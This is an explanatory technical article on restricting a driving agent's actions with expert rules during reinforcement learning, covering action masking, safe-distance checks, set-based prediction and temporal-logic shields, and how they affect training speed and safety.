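# Restricting a driving agent's actions with expert rules during reinforcement learning: safety and training speed compared with learning from scratch

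## How a driving agent learns by trial and error, and where rules can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. A driving agent that starts from random behaviour brakes for no reason, drifts out of its lane and hits other cars. Engineers can accept these early mistakes and penalise crashes heavily in the score. They can also write traffic rules and safety checks that block some actions during training. The choice affects how fast the agent learns, how often it crashes during training, and how well it drives afterwards.

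### One lane change in the terms of the field

A car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway is stuck behind a slow lorry, and a faster car is approaching from behind in the left lane. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for situations like this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

The state is the description of the situation that the agent receives at each decision, here a list of 29 numbers. Twenty-five give the position, speed and heading of the agent's own car and its four neighbours, front and rear in each lane. The other four give the current lane, the target lane, the desired speed and whether the car is close to the line between the lanes. The simulator supplies these numbers directly, whereas a real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. The agent has five actions: speed up,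 hold speed, slow down, change left and change right. A training step is one decision and the simulator's response, and an episode is a run of steps that ends at a collision or some other stopping point. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and is usually a neural network.

After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Suppose it gets 1 for a step at its desired speed, 0 for a step spent behind the lorry or changing lanes, and −20 for a collision. The agent's objective is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

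r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, pulling out at once in front of the fast car might bring rewards of 0, 1 and −20, for a return of 0.9 − 16.2 = −15.3. Waiting two steps for the car to pass and then changing lanes brings a reward of 0 for three steps and 1 at every step after that, for a return of 7.29 if the road stays clear indefinitely.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to keep its lane. They used forward speed as the reward and ended the episode at an infraction, so the value of a state corresponded to the average distance the car would travel before the next infraction.

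### Two ways to improve a policy

Q-learning estimates the action values directly. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new one, made up of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the agent rates changing left at 4, changes left, and hits the fast car on that same step. The crash ends the episode, so there is no next-state value to add, and with α = 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 1.6. A second identical crash lowers it to −0.56. The penalty also affects earlier actions, because an action that leads into a low-value state loses value on later visits. Twenty-nine numbers have far too many combinations for a table, so Yan and colleagues use deep Q-networks, in which a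 neural network estimates the values and a buffer of stored steps lets the algorithm reuse each crash many times.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions themselves. The one that recurs in driving research is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent drives for a while under its current policy. For each action in that batch, the algorithm estimates the advantage A = Q(s, a) − V(s), meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. One noisy batch can wreck a working policy if the update is too large, so PPO limits what the algorithm can gain from any single change. With ρ as the new probability of the action divided by the old one, it maximises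 the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If the policy changed left in 10% of such situations, the advantage is positive and ε = 0.2, there is nothing to gain in that round from going beyond 12%. Schulman and colleagues tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. They got 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without, the negative average being due to one task on which the policy ended up much worse than random.

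Deep Q-networks and PPO both need evidence about actions that currently look poor. If the first few lane changes end in collisions, an agent that always takes the best-looking action may stay behind a lorry and never learn that the same manoeuvre is safe five seconds later. Deep Q-networks therefore commonly take a random action some fraction of the time. PPO draws actions at random from its probabilities, often with a bonus for keeping them spread out. Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the commands of their real car, and had to balance the noise against the safety driver's comfort. Blocking actions reduces this exploration, which causes many of the early crashes.

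### Manoeuvres and steering angles

"Change left" is a high-level manoeuvre that takes several seconds, during which a separate controller turns the wheel. In the motorway experiments, this is CARLA's own controller. Other agents work the controls directly. Kendall and colleagues had the network output a continuous steering angle and target speed, after a discrete set of actions had produced jerky driving in simulation. Some designs fall between these two, with the agent choosing from a fixed set of control settings. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the agent 13 steering angles and seven accelerations to choose from, ten times per simulated second. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) combines 11 or 21 steering positions with two throttle settings,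 which makes 22 or 42 actions.

Whether the agent chooses among discrete manoeuvres or continuous commands affects how rules can be imposed. A program can test five manoeuvres one by one and remove the dangerous ones, but it cannot test every steering angle in a continuous range. It must instead compute a region of safe commands or correct the command that the agent produces. However, approving a manoeuvre such as "change left" means judging several seconds of driving to be safe in advance, and the car behind may speed up during that time.

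### Where expert knowledge can enter

An engineer who knows that cutting in front of a faster car is dangerous can penalize that action in the reward, remove it from the list of actions before the agent chooses, or correct the agent's choice afterwards.

A reward penalty discourages the agent from cutting in but does not prevent it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most common reward terms. A collision penalty does not work alone. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two agents whose only reward was a penalty for crashing, and the PPO version learned to avoid crashes by driving at almost zero speed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, notes that agents which learn safety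 from reward penalties can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, though they usually become safer with enough steps. The same holds for constrained optimisation, which sets a limit on expected violations alongside the reward.

The alternative is a rule check, a hand-written or computed test of whether an action is allowed in the current state. Actions that pass are permitted. In action masking, the check runs before the agent chooses, so the agent picks only from the permitted actions. For example, the check removes "change left" when a fast car is close behind in the left lane. In PPO, masking sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. If no action passes, a fallback controller such as safe adaptive cruise control can take over.

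If the check runs after the agent chooses an action, it intercepts a forbidden choice, such as "change left". Action replacement then substitutes a permitted action, such as holding speed. Action projection instead finds the permitted command nearest to the proposed one, which makes most sense for steering and acceleration, where commands are numbers and the nearest one is easy to identify.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction for shields, which are rule checks that engineers derive from a formal safety requirement and a model of the environment. It calls the two positions preemptive and post-posed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) uses the shorter terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield", and control engineers call such checks safety filters.

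Masking and replacement both keep the car from cutting in, but they affect the learning algorithm differently. With a mask, the car performs the action the agent chose. After a replacement, the car performs a different action, so the programmer has to decide how to score the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues give two options. The algorithm can punish the proposal, although the car never carried it out, or credit it with the reward the substitute earned. Punishing unsafe proposals does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy, and crediting them gives the agent no reason to drop them, so the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

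### What "from scratch" means

Learning from scratch means that the agent starts with random behaviour and trains on its own experience, with no human demonstrations and no blocked actions. Any caution it learns comes from rewards and penalties. People write those rewards and penalties, and researchers use "from scratch" and *tabula rasa* even for agents that have been given a lot of instruction this way.

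*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines *tabula rasa* training as training without earlier datasets or learned policies, which still allows hand-written rewards. *HuMBLE* (2026), on walking robots, applies the term to a baseline that learned its gait entirely from hand-crafted reward functions, without human motion data. The best-known driving example is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), in which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. In self-play, the same policy drives all the cars and learns from all of them. The policy never saw human driving, but it received rewards for reaching its goal and staying centred in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. These rewards and penalties encode much of the highway code. Sisask and colleagues, who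 follow a similar recipe, scale the collision penalty with speed, so that a crash at 30 metres per second is penalised four times as heavily as one at a standstill.

Some cases of learning from scratch are borderline. The network in Kendall and colleagues' car began with random parameters, and they describe it as learning from scratch, but a safety driver acted as a human fallback controller, taking the wheel whenever the car got into a position it could not recover from. The agents of Delavari and colleagues learn to drive by trial and error, but their image encoder is already trained. A restricted agent, which trains with a rule check on its actions, differs from an unrestricted one in which actions it can carry out, since both can start with random weights.

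### Steps, hours and crashes

"Faster" and "safer" can each refer to more than one thing in a comparison of restricted and unrestricted agents, and four quantities need separate accounts:

- Training steps: the number of decisions an agent needs to reach a given level. An agent that needs few has high sample efficiency. Delavari and colleagues count the steps until the average episode reward first reaches 60% of the best that any of their agents achieved.
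- Computing time: the hours on given hardware, including whatever the rule check itself takes.
- Crashes during training, while the agent is still exploring.
- Crashes after training, in test runs with learning and exploration switched off. A rule check may or may not still be running, and the figure means little unless the researchers specify which.

Agents trained for similar lengths of time can differ tenfold in the number of steps they take. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on the same hardware. The simpler one completed 630 years of driving, about eleven times as much as the other, a Transformer, which completed 57. On one standard set of CARLA routes, the Transformer still completed 84% of the route on average, against 56% for the simpler network, but both had overall driving scores of about 30 out of 100, which also deduct for infractions. An elaborate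 rule check can also reduce the number of steps an agent completes in a given time, because each step takes longer.

An algorithm can also learn faster than another but perform worse by the end of training. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, including ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, and ACER on 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average on 28 games and PPO on 19.

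Performance during training can also be a poor guide to how well the finished agent drives. Kendall and colleagues' car covered 298.8 metres in 35 training episodes, or about 8.5 metres per episode, before it could follow the lane. In the test, without the noise, it averaged 143 metres between takeovers. It needed one takeover on the 250-metre course, compared with 11 for a car that drove straight ahead.

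Crashes during training matter less in a simulator, where a collision only means a reset. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days at less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total, and the agent could learn from every crash. In a simulator, a rule check is therefore worth adding only if it reduces the number of training steps, shortens training time or produces a better final driver. It may even do harm by keeping the agent away from situations it will later need to get out of.

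Crashes are the main objection to training a driving agent on real roads. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) calls dependence on collisions an insurmountable barrier to real-world use, and Krasowski and colleagues consider hard guarantees during learning essential for safety-critical tasks in the physical world. Kendall and colleagues got around the problem by keeping the task very small, using a short private road, a limit of 10 km/h and a person ready to take over. A restriction that doubled the number of training steps could still be well worth using for an agent that learns in real traffic, but if the agent crashes only in simulation, the extra training would be justified only if it produced a better driver.

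## From traffic rules to a list of permitted actions

Some traffic rules convert almost word for word into a yes-or-no test on an action. A speed limit becomes a comparison of two numbers, and a ban on leaving the road removes "change left" when the car is already in the leftmost lane. Other rules are harder to convert. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead, but a program needs that distance in metres. For a lane change, the program also has to predict what several other drivers will do.

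### Vehicle limits, speed limits and the car in front

Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, trained a simulated car to merge where two roads join. Every car follows a fixed path, so the agent controls only its speed. Five times a second, it picks one of seven actions. It can change its current acceleration by −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m/s², brake hard at 4 m/s², or release the hard brake. Before each choice, three masks remove actions from the list, and the agent picks from those that remain.

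The kinematic mask keeps ordinary acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². Hu and colleagues also wanted to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 1 m/s³. The list of actions already enforces this limit, because a change of 0.2 m/s² in a fifth of a second is 1 m/s³. The traffic-rule mask enforces a speed limit of 20 or 15 m/s. An exception, modelled on real driving, lets a merging car exceed the limit over the last 100 metres before the roads meet.

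The safety mask keeps the car a safe distance behind the one in front. It relies on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, which gives the highest acceleration that suits the present gap:

a (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²), where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed limit, s the gap, Δv the speed at which the gap is closing and T the time gap the driver wants to keep. The smallest acceptable gap s₀ is 2 metres, a and b are the limits on acceleration and braking, and δ sets how sharply the car eases off near the speed limit. Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s where the speed limit is 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a car at the same speed, with T = 1.5 s, δ = 4 and a = b = 2 m/s². The desired gap s\* is then 24.5 metres, and the formula caps acceleration at about 0.62 m/s². If the car is already accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the mask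 keeps "+0.1" on the list and removes "+0.2".

These masks do not make merging safe by themselves. Hu and colleagues tested their agent against four other drivers in 100 random scenarios and gave all five the same masks. Their agent succeeded every time, but the others succeeded in only 77 to 94. The safety mask checks the gap to the car in front, but at a merge the danger often comes from a car alongside or slightly behind on the other road. Because all five drivers used the masks, the comparison also does not measure how much the masks contributed.

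Niu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method*, used a similar division into a rule mask and a safety mask for an ambulance or fire engine on a motorway. The rule mask blocks a right lane change from the rightmost lane and any acceleration beyond the maximum speed. The safety mask uses the lane-change protection built into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to block dangerous moves. This is convenient in simulation, where the program has the exact position and speed of every vehicle, but a real car would need a replacement.

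*EvoPlan* (2026) describes a method that extracts such rules from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving, so engineers do not have to write them by hand. The extracted rules are conventional: stop at a red light, stay under a speed cap that depends on the lane, and keep a minimum clearance and a minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). In simulation, these rules check a vision-language model that receives a camera image about once a second and picks "accelerate", "coast", "brake" or "emergency stop".

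### The safe distance in metres

A more exact test of distance starts from the worst thing the car in front can do, which is to brake as hard as possible. It then stops after vl²/(2a) metres, where vl is its speed and a its deceleration. The car behind travels vf·t metres during its reaction time t and needs another vf²/(2a) metres to stop, assuming that it brakes equally hard. It avoids a collision if the gap at the start is at least the difference between the two:

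d = (vf² − vl²) / (2a) + vf·t

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff set the braking deceleration a to 11.5 m/s², based on mid-sized cars such as the BMW 320i, and the reaction time t to 0.32 seconds. They use the formula in the reward to penalise an agent that drives too close, but it can also be used as a rule check. An agent driving at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s needs a gap of about 21.6 metres, made up of (900 − 625)/23 = 12.0 metres for the difference in braking distance and 30 × 0.32 = 9.6 metres for the reaction time. If the gap is only 20 metres, the check removes "speed up" and "hold speed" from the permitted actions.

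When the agent's car changes lanes, it also becomes the leader of the car behind it in the new lane. Suppose the agent's car is travelling at 30 m/s and the nearest car behind it in that lane is 25 metres back. If that following car is travelling at 33 m/s, it needs a gap of 18.8 metres, so the check allows the lane change. At 40 m/s it needs 43.2 metres, so the check forbids the lane change.

The result of the check depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. About 0.3 seconds is an assumption for automated vehicles, whereas *SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff, 2017) puts the reaction time of human drivers at about one second. If a person is driving the car approaching at 33 m/s, that car needs 8.2 + 33 = 41.2 metres, and the lane change that the check just allowed is unsafe. The assumed braking deceleration has a smaller but still noticeable effect. *SPOT* uses 8 m/s², about what tyres can deliver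 on a good dry road, and with that value the agent's car needs 26.8 metres behind the slower car instead of 21.6.

### Why one step ahead is not enough

Many dangerous actions cause no immediate harm. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 80 metres from the end of a stationary queue and with no free lane beside it, can hold its speed for two seconds without hitting anything. It is then 20 metres from the queue but needs 39 metres to stop, even braking at 11.5 m/s². Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every action now leads to a crash. A check that looks one second ahead permits "hold speed" until the queue is 30 metres away, which is too late. A check that looks two seconds ahead rejects it at 60 metres, which leaves enough room to stop on this road but not on a wet road where the car can brake at only 6 m/s² and needs 75 metres.

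Looking further ahead only moves the problem to the end of the longer period. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (2018), instead require every plan to end in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. They define this recursively, so a state is safe if the car has a collision-free path from it to another safe state. The definition starts with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in a place where traffic law lets it stand. A program can then work backwards to the states from which the car can reach that standstill without a collision, then to the states from which it can reach those, and so on.

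Working out the full set this way takes too long for a car in traffic, so Pek and Althoff compute a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. A state is in the smaller set if the car has the safe distance to the vehicle ahead, or if it has enough room to swerve into the next lane and would have the safe distance there. At high speed, swerving usually takes less road than braking. The computation grows only linearly with the number of other vehicles.

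The survey by Krasowski and colleagues likewise requires any rule check to permit an action only if every state that could follow is safe and has at least one permitted action. By induction, a car that starts in a safe state with a permitted action never runs out of them. The check may reject some safe actions, since proving safety often requires conservative approximations, but it must never permit an unsafe one.

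### Every place the other cars could reach

A safe-distance test assumes that the other cars will stay in their lanes. Set-based prediction removes this assumption by computing every position that each car could occupy over the next few seconds. It permits a manoeuvre only if the agent's car stays clear of all of them. Koschi and Althoff built SPOT, an open-source tool, to make these predictions.

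For example, a car in the next lane might be driving at 30 m/s and able to accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds, its reference point lies within a circle centred where the car would be at constant velocity. The radius is ½ · 8 · t², which is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. After two seconds, the car could therefore be 44 to 76 metres further on and up to 16 metres to either side. The tool enlarges this region by the car's length and width and by the measurement error in its position and speed. It also covers whole time intervals, so that it cannot miss a collision between two points in time.

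A region this large would block most of the motorway, so the tool shrinks it using physics and traffic law. Because engine power is limited, a car in this model travelling at 30 m/s can accelerate forward at only half the maximum rate, which reduces the furthest distance it can reach from 76 metres to about 67. The tool also assumes that cars do not reverse along a lane, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and stop accelerating at 1.2 times the speed limit, which allows for ordinary speeding.

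The prediction of where other vehicles could go also excludes the space immediately ahead of and behind the agent's car. A driver in the next lane could swerve into that space at any moment, and allowing for this would rule out almost every plan. German law forbids a lane change that endangers the traffic behind, and the Vienna Convention requires sufficient distance between successive vehicles. Koschi and Althoff therefore assume that no driver moves in closer than the safe distance. They calculate that distance with a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds, because a shorter distance excludes less space and so keeps the prediction cautious.

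When a driver breaks a traffic rule, the tool adjusts its prediction for that car alone. If the car exceeds 1.2 times the speed limit, the tool raises that factor. If the car crosses into a lane for oncoming traffic, the tool extends the prediction to such lanes. Either change enlarges the predicted region and leaves the agent fewer permitted actions. Predicting three seconds ahead took less than 0.05 seconds on a laptop in every scenario that Koschi and Althoff tried.

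The agent's own path is the other half of the comparison. An action such as "change left" doesn't specify a path, so Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use a motion planner to produce one. The planner generates many candidate paths up to 2.7 seconds long, with different durations, final speeds and sideways positions, discards those the car could not physically drive, and selects the best of the rest. The lane change takes two seconds. The program then adds a full emergency stop to the end of the path. The car never drives this last part, which is used only to check that it could still stop safely when the planned path ends.

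The manoeuvre passes if the area swept by the car does not overlap any predicted region in any interval, and if the end state is invariably safe. The program tests every manoeuvre this way and gives the agent a list of those that pass. The agent cannot abandon a lane change once it begins. Agents trained with this check on recorded German motorway traffic caused no collisions.

The guarantee limits how freely the car can move. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes worst-case predictions as so conservative that a car may have trouble finding any plan. One alternative in Delavari and colleagues' overview of masking is to forecast where other cars will probably be and block only those places. This leaves more room to drive, but another driver who does something improbable can still cause a collision.

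### Computing a shield as a game

Set-based prediction repeats its calculations at every decision. Alshiekh and colleagues do the work before training starts. They begin with a safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". A ban on entering a junction at a red light can be written as

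G(red → ¬enter)

They combine this with a simplified model of the surroundings that has a finite number of states. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it has to include everything that could really happen.

A program turns the requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that records whether a violation has occurred. It then pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the model, and these pairs become the positions in a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent that controls the surroundings. On each turn, the opponent picks any event the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The opponent wins if a violation ever occurs.

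The program solves the game by starting with all positions that are not violations. It deletes every position from which the opponent can force the play out of the remaining set on the next turn. Each deletion can create more such positions, so the program repeats this step until there are none left to delete. The remaining positions form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if it is certain to keep the play inside that region.

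For example, suppose a car moves a whole number of squares per step and can change its speed by one square per step. It is moving at 3, with 8 free squares between it and a wall. If it speeds up to 4, it has 4 squares left. Braking to 3 on the next step leaves it 1 square, and it hits the wall on the step after that, even if it brakes to 2. If it holds its speed at 3 instead, it has 5 squares left and needs only 3 to stop. The program works backward from the crash. It first deletes the position "speed 3 with one square left", because even braking causes a crash. It then deletes "speed 4 with four squares left", because every action from there leads to a deleted position or a crash. The shield therefore removes "speed up" two steps before the step on which the car would hit the wall.

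In the paper's worked example, a water tank, the opponent has real choices. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 positions. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow could fill the tank. The shield has to allow for every inflow and outflow in the model, even though opening the valve may well not cause an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is also the least restrictive possible, meaning that it removes an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could make a violation unavoidable.

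In their driving experiment, a car learns to go clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel image. At each step it moves 3 pixels and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network chooses among eight headings based on the car's position and direction. It receives a reward for clockwise movement, and hitting a wall brings a penalty and a restart. The only input to the shield is which side of the car has a wall within 60 pixels. That is enough because the tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so the car can still turn away from a wall at that distance. Computing the shield took two seconds.

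The unshielded agent earned more reward over time but was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shielded agent that was not punished for its rejected choices learned faster and never crashed. The experiment has no other traffic and the walls do not move, so it demonstrates the method more than it tests driving.

The other experiments are no closer to real traffic, but they vary the task more. In two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured squares in order, only the unshielded agents broke the safety rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with a moving opponent, only one agent found the best route. It submitted its three top-ranked actions in order, the shield carried out the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for the rejected ones. In the water tank, both kinds of agent reached the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much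 sooner. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing but made no difference to the agent's performance.

All of these problems are small. The number of positions in the game is the number of states in the automaton multiplied by the number in the model, and the model grows with every vehicle. If each car can be in any of 100 places at any of 20 speeds, one car has 2,000 states and two cars have 4 million combinations. Five cars, as in Yan and colleagues' motorway example, have about 3 × 10¹⁶. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small sets of discrete states. They say the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, and the work of checking actions with the length of the formula.

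Delayed information adds to the count because the program has to consider everything that could have happened since the last observation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, describes a shield in CARLA for two cars approaching a junction without traffic lights, where the agent receives information about the other car late. Constructing the shield took 1.5 seconds in the easiest case, and 13, 48 and 167 seconds as the delay grew. The shield also intervened earlier when the delay was longer, since the other car might have been accelerating in the meantime.

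*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) partly addresses this by dividing the problem into linked parts and computing their shields in parallel. A coarser model also helps, as with the pixel car, but it usually forbids more actions because it groups many different situations together and must allow for the worst of them. Set-based prediction avoids the list of positions by calculating with geometric regions. The effort grows only polynomially with the number of quantities that describe the system, which is a large part of the method's appeal for motorway driving.

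### What the engineer has to supply

None of these checks works without information about the road and the other drivers, and the stronger ones need more of it.

| Check | Road and own car | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Three masks of Hu and colleagues | Acceleration limits, speed limit, distance to the merge | Distance and speed of the car in front |
| Safe distance | Speed and braking power | Distance, speed, braking power and reaction time of the cars ahead and behind |
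| Set-based prediction | Map of the lanes with their directions and speed limits, and a model of the car's movement | Position, speed and size with error margins, maximum acceleration, and the traffic rules they can be expected to follow |
| Temporal-logic shield | Finite model of how each action changes the situation | Every move they could make, written into the model |

To account for cars that the sensors cannot see, Pek and Althoff place an imaginary stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensors' range, so that their car can always stop within that range. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees safety only while the surroundings behave as its model allows, because the method counts any position reached through other behaviour as a win for the agent. A wrong model or a faulty sensor can undermine any of the four checks.

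Most proofs of this type also guarantee less than complete safety. No car can avoid every collision that another driver could cause, and Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that researchers often settle for legal safety, which requires only that the agent's car not be at fault. Koschi and Althoff follow this principle for cars that cut in. As soon as a car does so, the tool predicts its movements in the new lane, and the agent's car tries to restore the distance. If it cannot and they crash, the other driver is responsible.

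### When no action passes

In dense traffic, the regions that surrounding cars could occupy in the worst case can cover so much of the road that no manoeuvre passes the safety check. The agent still has to act, and choosing the least bad forbidden action would give up the safety guarantee. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use a safe adaptive cruise control as the fallback, which keeps the car in its lane and regulates the distance to the car ahead. Its designers have proved that it remains safe indefinitely.

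Koschi and Althoff propose that the car plan a long manoeuvre based on what other drivers will probably do. The program verifies only the first part against the worst case, together with a fail-safe path from the end of that part to a safe state. While the car drives the verified part, the program tries to verify the next one. If it succeeds, the car continues and the program stores a new fail-safe path. If it fails, the car follows the stored path. The car can therefore plan to overtake on optimistic assumptions without relying on them for safety.

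A temporal-logic shield needs no separate fallback as long as the car starts inside the winning region and the model is correct. Every position in that region has at least one permitted action, because the solver has removed any position without one. Hand-written masks don't guarantee this, so their designers have to make sure that some action, such as braking, is always permitted.

A fallback keeps the car safe but gives the agent little to learn from. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent cannot explore enough to find the best action if it must choose from only the one or few actions that a check can verify in the time available. When there is no time to test every alternative, they consider action replacement using the fallback the only feasible option.

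## Removing forbidden manoeuvres before the agent chooses

An action mask limits the agent's choice to manoeuvres that pass the rule check. The calculation that updates the policy has to use the same mask. Programmers can easily get this wrong without noticing, because the car performs only permitted manoeuvres either way.

### Masking the probabilities

A policy network for discrete actions produces one number per action, called a score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores l into probabilities:

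π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b))

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all score 1, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. For a driving agent, these could be "hold speed", "slow down", "change left" and "change right". Suppose a fast car is approaching in the left lane and the rule check forbids "change left". Before applying the softmax, the program replaces that action's score with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million. The probability of "change left" falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to one third each.

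The mask keeps the probabilities of the permitted actions in the same proportions. If the network gives 60% to the forbidden lane change and 20%, 15% and 5% to the three permitted actions, masking raises those three to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe the same operation as dividing each permitted action's probability by the total for all permitted actions. A mask can also cover only part of an action. Delavari and colleagues mention a design in which traffic rules mask the agent's lane changes but not its continuous speed commands.

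The mask also changes what the agent learns. A policy-gradient method adjusts the scores to make the chosen action more likely if the outcome was good. For a return of 1, the gradient is 1 minus the action's own probability for the chosen action, and minus the probability for each of the others. If the agent chose "hold speed", the numbers are:

| | Hold speed | Slow down | Change left | Change right |
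|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The program has replaced the score for "change left" with a constant, so a small change in the original score would not affect what the car does. The gradient for that score is therefore zero, and this step does not directly raise or lower it. The score can still change, because the same network weights produce the scores for every situation, and updates from other situations change those weights.

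If only one action passes the check, its masked probability is 1 and the gradient is zero for every score, so the agent's policy learns nothing from that step.

### The policy that the gradient improves

The masked gradient is a valid policy gradient, even though the mask comes from a program outside the network. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the network's weights so that the expected return rises fastest, and it requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to those weights. Huang and Ontañón point out that, in any given state, a mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax, so the masked probabilities meet this requirement.

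The gradient is that of the masked policy, meaning the network and the mask together. This policy drives the car and collects the experience, so it is the right one to improve during training. The proof does not cover how the network would drive without the mask.

With PPO, the programmer also has to store the mask used at each step. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one, and both must be calculated with the same mask. If a program compared an old masked probability of 0.33 with a new unmasked one of 0.25, the ratio would be about 0.75 even though the policy had not changed. With ε = 0.2, this ratio is outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

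### Masking in Q-learning

A deep Q-network estimates action values and has no probabilities to rescale. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes three places where the mask has to apply instead. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the permitted actions only. When it acts greedily, it takes the permitted action with the highest value. In the update, the maximum over next actions covers only those that the check permits in the next state s′:

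target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over permitted a′ only

The masks on exploration and on the greedy choice keep the car within the rules. The mask in the learning target does not affect what the car does at that moment, so a programmer can leave it out and see no violation.

Suppose the agent speeds up, receives a reward of 0 and ends up close behind a lorry, with a fast car approaching on the left. In this new state, the network's estimated values are 5 for "hold speed", 3 for "slow down" and 9 for "change left", but the check forbids "change left". With γ = 0.9, the correct target for speeding up uses the highest value among the permitted actions, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Taking the maximum over all actions would include the forbidden lane change and give 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

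The network's value of 9 is an untested estimate, because the agent has never changed left in such a situation. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent would try the action and the crash penalty would lower the value. A masked agent never tries it, so its own experience can't correct the estimate, and each update passes the error back to the actions that led there. The agent may learn to seek out situations that have high estimated values only because of a manoeuvre it will not be allowed to make.

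Value estimates that are too low do no harm, since they don't affect the maximum. Estimates that are too high are most dangerous where the true values are negative, as they often are under heavy crash penalties, because an untried action whose value is still near its starting point of zero then looks better than every permitted one.

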